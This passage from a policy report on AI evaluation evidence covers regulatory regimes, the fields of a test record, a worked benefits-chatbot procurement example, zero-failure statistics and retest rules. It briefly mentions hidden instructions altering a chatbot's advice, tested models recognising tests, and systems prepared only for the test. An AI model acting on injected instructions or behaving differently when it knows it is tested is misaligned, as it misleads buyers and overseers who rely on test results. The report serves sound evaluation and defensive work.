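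The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair even if the company made no false statement. The practice must cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An agent that broke into a customer's bank account might meet this standard. A break-in during a laboratory test would be a harder case, because the victim might not be a consumer of the product.

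The FTC's penalties are weaker than its investigative powers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the first case mostly serves to put the company under an order. Later violations of that order can bring penalties of more than $50,000 each. By contrast, a vendor that knowingly lies in a federal contract can owe triple damages.

Developers could respond to the inquiries by publishing less. Much of what outsiders know about recent incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures, and a lawyer who has received a 50-page demand may well advise a company to stop disclosing. New York employers faced a similar choice when publishing a bad audit was riskier than hiding it. The FTC could reduce this risk by concentrating on unqualified promises of safety and saying publicly that it will not treat an accurate test result as deceptive just because it later fails to predict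 an incident.

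## A baseline bundle and how to read it

A baseline bundle is the minimum set of test records and supporting documents that a system should have before deployment. No law, contract or certificate described so far calls for the whole set, but together they cover most of it.

### What the cases require

| Case | Who receives the evidence | Fixed tests or pass marks | Who attests | If the evidence is wrong |
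|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national standard | Provincial and national regulators | Both, in the reference methods | The provider; officials then accept or reject the filing | Revision and resubmission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities on request; a notified body for some systems | Fixed subjects; the provider sets metrics and pass marks | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | Correction, withdrawal from sale, fines |
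| European Code of Practice | The AI Office | Four fixed risks; the developer sets the risk tiers | Nobody; the developer justifies its own release decision | Restrictions, recall, fines |
| California's SB 53 | The public, in summary | Neither | Nobody; the developer summarises its assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US federal purchasing | The agency | Neither, unless the agency sets them | The vendor, and sometimes its suppliers | Contract remedies; triple damages for knowing falsehoods |
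| European model clauses | The buyer | The parties fill them in | The supplier | Default under the main contract |
| GovAI FactSheet in a contract | The buyer | Neither | The vendor | Breach, and possibly termination |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Customers see the certificate | Neither | A certification body | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| SOC 2 | Customers see the report | Neither | An accounting firm gives an opinion | Discipline by the profession or a licensing board |
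| AIUC-1 | Customers see the certificate | Fixed risk categories; no pass mark in the testing control | An auditor that AIUC accredits | Possible loss of the certificate |
| White House accord | A board committee | Neither | An outside auditor or evaluator | No stated consequence |
| New York City's hiring law | The public, in summary | A fixed metric without a pass mark | Nobody; an independent auditor calculates the ratios | Small fines for using a tool without a valid audit |

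China's standard is the only one that sets pass marks for a system's answers. Elsewhere, a regulator, a buyer and an auditor may each choose a different passing score. They can all use the same test record only if it includes the counts and definitions behind the score.

The penalties are heaviest for specific statements of fact, so vendors have a reason to stay vague. A fixed list of fields makes vague answers easier to spot.

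### Current guidance on reporting a test

NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026 for people who run automated benchmarks, covers defining the objective, running the test and reporting the result. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not claiming more than the benchmark covers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), builds on the draft with more detailed advice for outside testers. The network leaves red teaming and the interpretation of results to other documents.

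*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the test's construction, the effort to bring out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the scores used for comparison and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. All the information must be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for details published elsewhere.

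STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if the report gave readers enough information to see its flaws.

Several of STREAM's criteria would also be useful outside biology. Developers should state, preferably before the test, which scores would count as strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 percent on an easy laboratory quiz is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill. Developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and any notable disagreements among them.

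Many published results lack much more basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the model, benchmark and metric combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. The analysis covered public benchmark results of all kinds, so private safety files may be better or worse.

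There is less guidance for whole systems. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a July 2026 draft, provides NIST templates for models and datasets but leaves systems to future work because, according to the draft, documentation practices for systems are less mature. The default model template recommends evaluation results but does not require them. A city that buys a chatbot therefore needs more than a completed model template.

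*A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from TAIRC, which researches AI evaluation, comes closer to what such a city needs. TAIRC wants a dated configuration record that links the vendor's general documents to the exact service under evaluation.

### The fields of a test record

In the tables and lists below, "rule" means at least one law, code, model contract or certification scheme requires the item. "Guidance" means published advice recommends it. "Proposal" means the item is a synthesis that goes further than either. A rule for one kind of product is only a recommendation for others.

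| Field | What to record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and configuration | Product and model versions; instructions, filters, data sources, tools and settings; the company hosting the model | Rule for the version; guidance for the rest |
| Date | When the test took place and when someone signed the report | Rule |
| Intended use | The task, the users and their languages; uses to avoid | Rule for the purpose; guidance for prohibited uses |
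| Method | Benchmark, red teaming or user trial; the procedure; the number of attempts per case | Rule for the procedure; guidance for attempts |
| Sample | Number of cases, their source and how testers chose them; any overlap with cases used to improve the system | Rule for the data's main characteristics; guidance for size and overlap |
| Scoring | The definition of a failure; who or what marked the answers; the pass mark | Rule for metrics and thresholds; guidance for checking the marker |
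| Result with uncertainty | Counts, percentages and a plausible range | Rule for the result; guidance for the range |
| Tester and interests | Who designed, ran, marked and paid for the test; their other business with the supplier | Rule for a responsible signatory; proposal for interests |
| Failures | Number, type and severity | Rule |
| Fixes and retests | The change, with results before and after it; a retest on fresh cases | Rule for decisions on fixes; proposal for fresh cases |
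| Expiry | The changes and the date after which nobody should rely on the result | Proposal |

The model's name alone does not identify the version. NAAIMES warns that hosting companies can serve the same model with different context lengths, which limit how much text it can take in, or with quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely to save money. Testers should therefore name the host and compare a few early results with published scores.

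The sample must also be separate from the cases that developers used to improve the system. NAAIMES calls reusing those cases for testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the cases to adjust the system and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final test. A supplier with 1,000 past enquiries would then have at most 300 for the final test.

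If a language model marks the answers, people should mark a representative sample of them too. The tester should keep the logs of both the tested model and the marker, label each run as a trial or a final test, and note any sign that the tested model recognised the test.

### Which tests to include

| Test | A failure by a benefits-advice chatbot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the intended task | It gives the wrong income limit | Rule |
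| Differences between groups | It gives worse advice to people who write in simple English | Rule |
| Harmful or illegal content | It explains how to hide income | Rule |
| Unnecessary refusals | It will not explain how to appeal | Rule |
| Data leaks | It reveals another resident's claim | Rule |
| Hostile prompts | A hidden instruction changes its advice | Rule |
| Changes in wording | A spelling mistake turns a correct answer into a wrong one | Rule |
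| Handover to staff | A resident facing eviction never reaches a person | Proposal |

An agent needs more tests because it can act on its mistakes. AIUC-1 already covers unsafe tool calls. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models with five runs per task, recommends running every task several times. Repeated runs can reveal differences that an average score hides. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70 percent of attempts. The first always fails the same 30 percent of tasks, so the buyer can block those tasks. The second has a 70 percent chance on every task, so it would complete a given task correctly five times in a row only about 17 percent of the time.

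The Princeton researchers also recommend rewording the instructions, simulating technical faults, checking whether the agent knows when it is likely to fail, and rating the severity of each failure. They found that agents often coped well with real technical faults but had trouble with rephrased requests. They also read transcripts from a customer-service benchmark and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Final accuracy scores would not have revealed this.

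High-stakes uses need further evidence. For a frontier model, that includes evidence on the European Code's four systemic risks, tests with safeguards switched off, and reports from outside evaluators. For software that decides claims or diagnoses patients, the tester should report the worst results as well as the average, and compare the software with qualified people on the same cases. An outside tester should also repeat the tests that matter most to the decision, though for most such systems this is only a proposal.

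### The supporting documents

The test records need a few other documents to make them usable:

- the buyer's statement of the task, the people it affects, the prohibited uses and how well the present service performs (guidance);
- a configuration record for the product on offer (guidance);
- the model developer's system card (rule in US federal purchasing, where a model or data card can take its place);
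- a risk assessment and a signed release decision, with reasons for accepting any remaining failures (rule);
- instructions for use, including known limits (rule);
- a plan for monitoring the system and handling incidents (rule for monitoring, guidance for incidents);
- a log of changes and retests (guidance for the changes, proposal for linking each one to a retest);
- any certificate or audit report, with its full scope (proposal).

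The buyer should write its statement first. Otherwise, TAIRC points out, an agency risks evaluating a broadly capable product before deciding what it wants the product to do. The monitoring plan may be the hardest document to write well, because monitoring methods are still developing. NIST's report on post-deployment monitoring (2026) describes repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

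### A city buys a benefits-advice chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing and income benefits. The supplier builds it on another company's language model and connects it to the city's benefit pages. The city expects 50,000 conversations a year. This is the supplier's record of the accuracy test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Chatbot 2.3; the developer's June 2026 model on the developer's own servers; instructions version 14; standard filter on; city pages as of 1 November; no tools |
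| Date | 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| Intended use | General advice to adults in English; no decisions on claims |
| Method | One complete conversation for each past enquiry |
| Sample | 300 enquiries that the supplier drew at random from 1,000 the city received in 2025; the other 700 served to improve the chatbot |
| Scoring | Two city caseworkers marked each conversation. Advice that could cost a resident money or a legal deadline counts as a serious failure. Pass mark, set on 1 November: no serious failures |
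| Result | 0 serious failures in 300; 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent |
| Tester and interests | The supplier's staff ran the test; the city paid the caseworkers |
| Failures | 18 minor ones, such as an old telephone number |
| Fixes and retests | Version 2.2 failed seriously on six of the 700 other enquiries, all about a new income limit. The supplier corrected the source and tested version 2.3 on the 300 fresh enquiries |
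| Expiry | 13 November 2027, or any earlier change to the model, instructions, filters, data sources, tools or use |

This record is much better than a claim of "100 percent accuracy", but the test result is still compatible with many serious failures in 50,000 conversations.

### What zero failures in 300 means

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual formula for a margin of error does not work when the event has never occurred. With no failures in 300 conversations, the formula gives a failure rate of zero and a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that the chatbot could never fail.

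A better method is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean test very surprising. If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this chance at 5 percent and solves for *p*:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
>
> *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
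>
> For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication yet.

For the city, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent, which means up to 500 serious failures in 50,000 conversations a year. The true number could be zero, but a chatbot that failed 1 percent of the time would pass a test like this about once in 20 attempts. To bring the bound down to 50 failures a year, the supplier would need about 3,000 test conversations with no serious failures. A single failure in the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6 percent, or nearly 800 conversations a year.

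The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the supplier had taken 30 enquiries and reworded each one ten times, the 300 conversations might contain little more information than 30, and the bound could be close to 10 percent. NIST's AI 800-3 report presents a statistical model for benchmark results that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. A small supplier can avoid much of the problem by drawing separate enquiries, as this one did.

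Finally, the trials must resemble real use. The 2025 enquiries came from people who phoned or wrote to the city, and some of them spoke to staff who asked helpful questions. Chatbot users may type only half a sentence. If 5,000 of the 50,000 conversations were in Spanish, which nobody tested, and the chatbot failed seriously in 5 percent of those, there would be 250 serious failures that the calculation does not cover.

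### Three readings of the same record

In Europe, a regulator would first check which rules apply. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that gives general advice is probably not covered, but one that asks for a resident's income and replies "you do not qualify" might be. The regulator should therefore ask for transcripts of conversations about residents' own circumstances.

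The regulator can conclude from the record that the supplier tested an identified version against a pass mark it had set beforehand. The record does not establish that a possible 1 percent failure rate is acceptable for people who depend on benefits, or that the chatbot serves different groups equally well. The regulator still has to ask for results by group and for the name of the person who signed the report. A consumer protection agency could also check the supplier's advertising, since the test would not support a claim such as "never gives wrong advice".

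To decide whether to buy, the city needs to know how well its present service performs. If its phone staff give seriously wrong advice in 2 percent of calls, the chatbot would be an improvement even at the upper bound of its failure rate, provided the test resembles real use. If the staff's rate is 0.2 percent, the test is too small to show that the chatbot is as good, and the supplier would need about 1,500 clean conversations to show it. The cost of a failure matters too. If residents lose an average of $400 per failure, 500 failures a year would cost them $200,000.

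The city must also ask for the other tests in the bundle, since this record contains nothing about data leaks or hostile prompts. The supplier may not have the model developer's test logs. Their absence matters less for accuracy, because the supplier tested the complete chatbot, than for rare dangers that 300 ordinary enquiries would not reveal. The city can also write new test questions and keep them from the supplier. Under US federal guidance, according to TAIRC, agencies should similarly use their own data for continuing independent evaluation, and that data should resemble real use and be unavailable to the vendor.

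On this evidence, the city could reasonably run a limited pilot in English with an easy handover to staff. It should not open the service in Spanish or let caseworkers rely on the chatbot to decide claims.

An auditor has the narrower task of checking whether the record is accurate. After inspecting the logs, the auditor might confirm that version 2.3 had no serious failures in 300 conversations under the stated definition, but not that it "gives safe advice".

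The auditor must ask whether the supplier ran the test more than once. A chatbot that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of getting through at least one of ten independent 300-enquiry tests without a failure. The auditor should also check that none of the 300 enquiries is among the 700 the supplier used to improve the chatbot, and that the caseworkers marked the conversations without seeing each other's answers.

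A small spot check of the marking would not be enough. If the auditor re-marked a random 60 of the 300 conversations and found no mistakes, the other 240 could still plausibly contain about 13 serious failures that the caseworkers had missed, a failure rate of more than 4 percent across all 300. Re-marking every conversation at five minutes each would take 25 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend confirming the main result.

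### When a test record expires

After a product changes, its test record is still an accurate account of past tests but is no longer good evidence about the product on sale. TAIRC notes that a file "can become misleading without containing a single false statement". China's standard requires a new assessment after an important update, and the EU AI Act requires one after a substantial modification. Those terms are open to interpretation, so the bundle uses the specific list proposed below.

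| Change | Example | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer replaces the June model, or the host starts serving a compressed copy | All tests |
| Instructions | The supplier limits answers to 100 words | Accuracy, refusals, hostile prompts and handover |
| Filters | The supplier loosens a filter that blocked questions about eviction | Harmful content, refusals, data leaks and hostile prompts |
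| Data sources | The city publishes new income limits | Accuracy on the affected benefits; data leaks if the source holds personal data |
| Tools | The chatbot gains the ability to submit a claim | All tests, plus those for agents |
| Use | The city adds Spanish, or staff begin using the chatbot to decide claims | All tests on a new sample, and a new check of which laws apply |

Retesting everything after each small edit would be expensive, so the city could keep a fixed set of 50 conversations for quick checks. Fifty clean results would rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent, so the quick check would catch a badly broken update but could not replace the main test. A spelling correction in the instructions might need only the quick check, while a new model needs the main test.

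The city may not always learn when the developer makes a change, so it should also run the quick check every week. One different answer would be weak evidence of a change. NAAIMES notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. A sudden rise from no failures to six in 50 would justify pausing the service until the supplier explains it.

The record also needs an end date, because even if the product stays the same, a new benefit or a wave of redundancies could bring questions that nobody asked in 2025. Twelve months is a sensible maximum for a service like this, and matches the frequency of AIUC-1's testing control. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and specify who pays for the retests.

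### Does a fixed bundle invite box-ticking?

A supplier could fill in every field for an easy test and present the result as proof of safety. Forms also have a poor record. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation that evaluators must fill in by hand duplicates work and has historically had little uptake. Many GovAI FactSheets contained no performance figures.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a different approach, in which organisations build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The bundle is compatible with this approach because it fixes the fields and subjects but lets the parties set the questions and pass marks. For instance, a benefits chatbot and a travel planner would both need an accuracy test, but with different questions and definitions of a serious failure.

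Concrete wording in the fields also matters, because a supplier can answer a vague prompt with a paragraph of marketing. McCaslin and colleagues rejected prompts such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" in favour of specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Suppliers should also be able to enter "Not tested" if they give a reason, because a visible gap is more useful to the buyer than a meaningless test.

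As in China, questions that the supplier has not seen can reveal whether it prepared the system only for the test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process images as well as text. A city can run a similar test on a small scale with 100 unpublished enquiries.

Buyers, too, can treat the bundle as a formality, collecting it without reading it. TAIRC's remedy is to require a written record that would let a qualified reviewer reconstruct the decision without relying on the sales presentation. The city should therefore write down which result persuaded it, which failure worried it most and what it did about that failure.

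The burden on small suppliers is a stronger objection to the bundle than the risk of box-ticking. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. For a low-risk product, a sensible minimum would be one page with the version, the date, the source and number of test cases, the definition of a failure, the counts and the known failures. The full bundle is justified when a mistake could take away someone's income, health or liberty.

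### Does disclosure help attackers?

Amironesei and Dunietz list misuse and attacks among the possible results of publishing detailed documentation. A red-team record that contains a working attack could help someone repeat it, and the questions or answers in a test of biological knowledge could contain dangerous information.

The bundle doesn't require the supplier to publish everything. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less comprehensive than those for customers or regulators. The city's supplier could divide its records like this:

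- The public sees the version, the date, the subjects of the tests, the sample sizes, the counts and the known limits.
- The city also sees the configuration, the types of failure and the fixes, under a confidentiality agreement.
- The auditor and any regulator with the legal power to demand them see the prompts and full transcripts, on a secure system if necessary.

STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the model report. The statement should specify what the independent party read and checked, because "we reviewed the evaluation" could mean a week reading the transcripts or an hour watching a slide presentation.

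Delaying publication can reduce the remaining risk. Suppose testers find that three of 200 hostile prompts make the chatbot reveal personal data. The supplier should tell the city immediately, but it can wait to publish the number until it has fixed the flaw and retested the chatbot. It can keep the prompts confidential, since similar ones may work on other companies' products. If the supplier cannot fix the flaw, the city should disconnect the chatbot from personal data, because an attacker could find the flaw even if it were kept secret.
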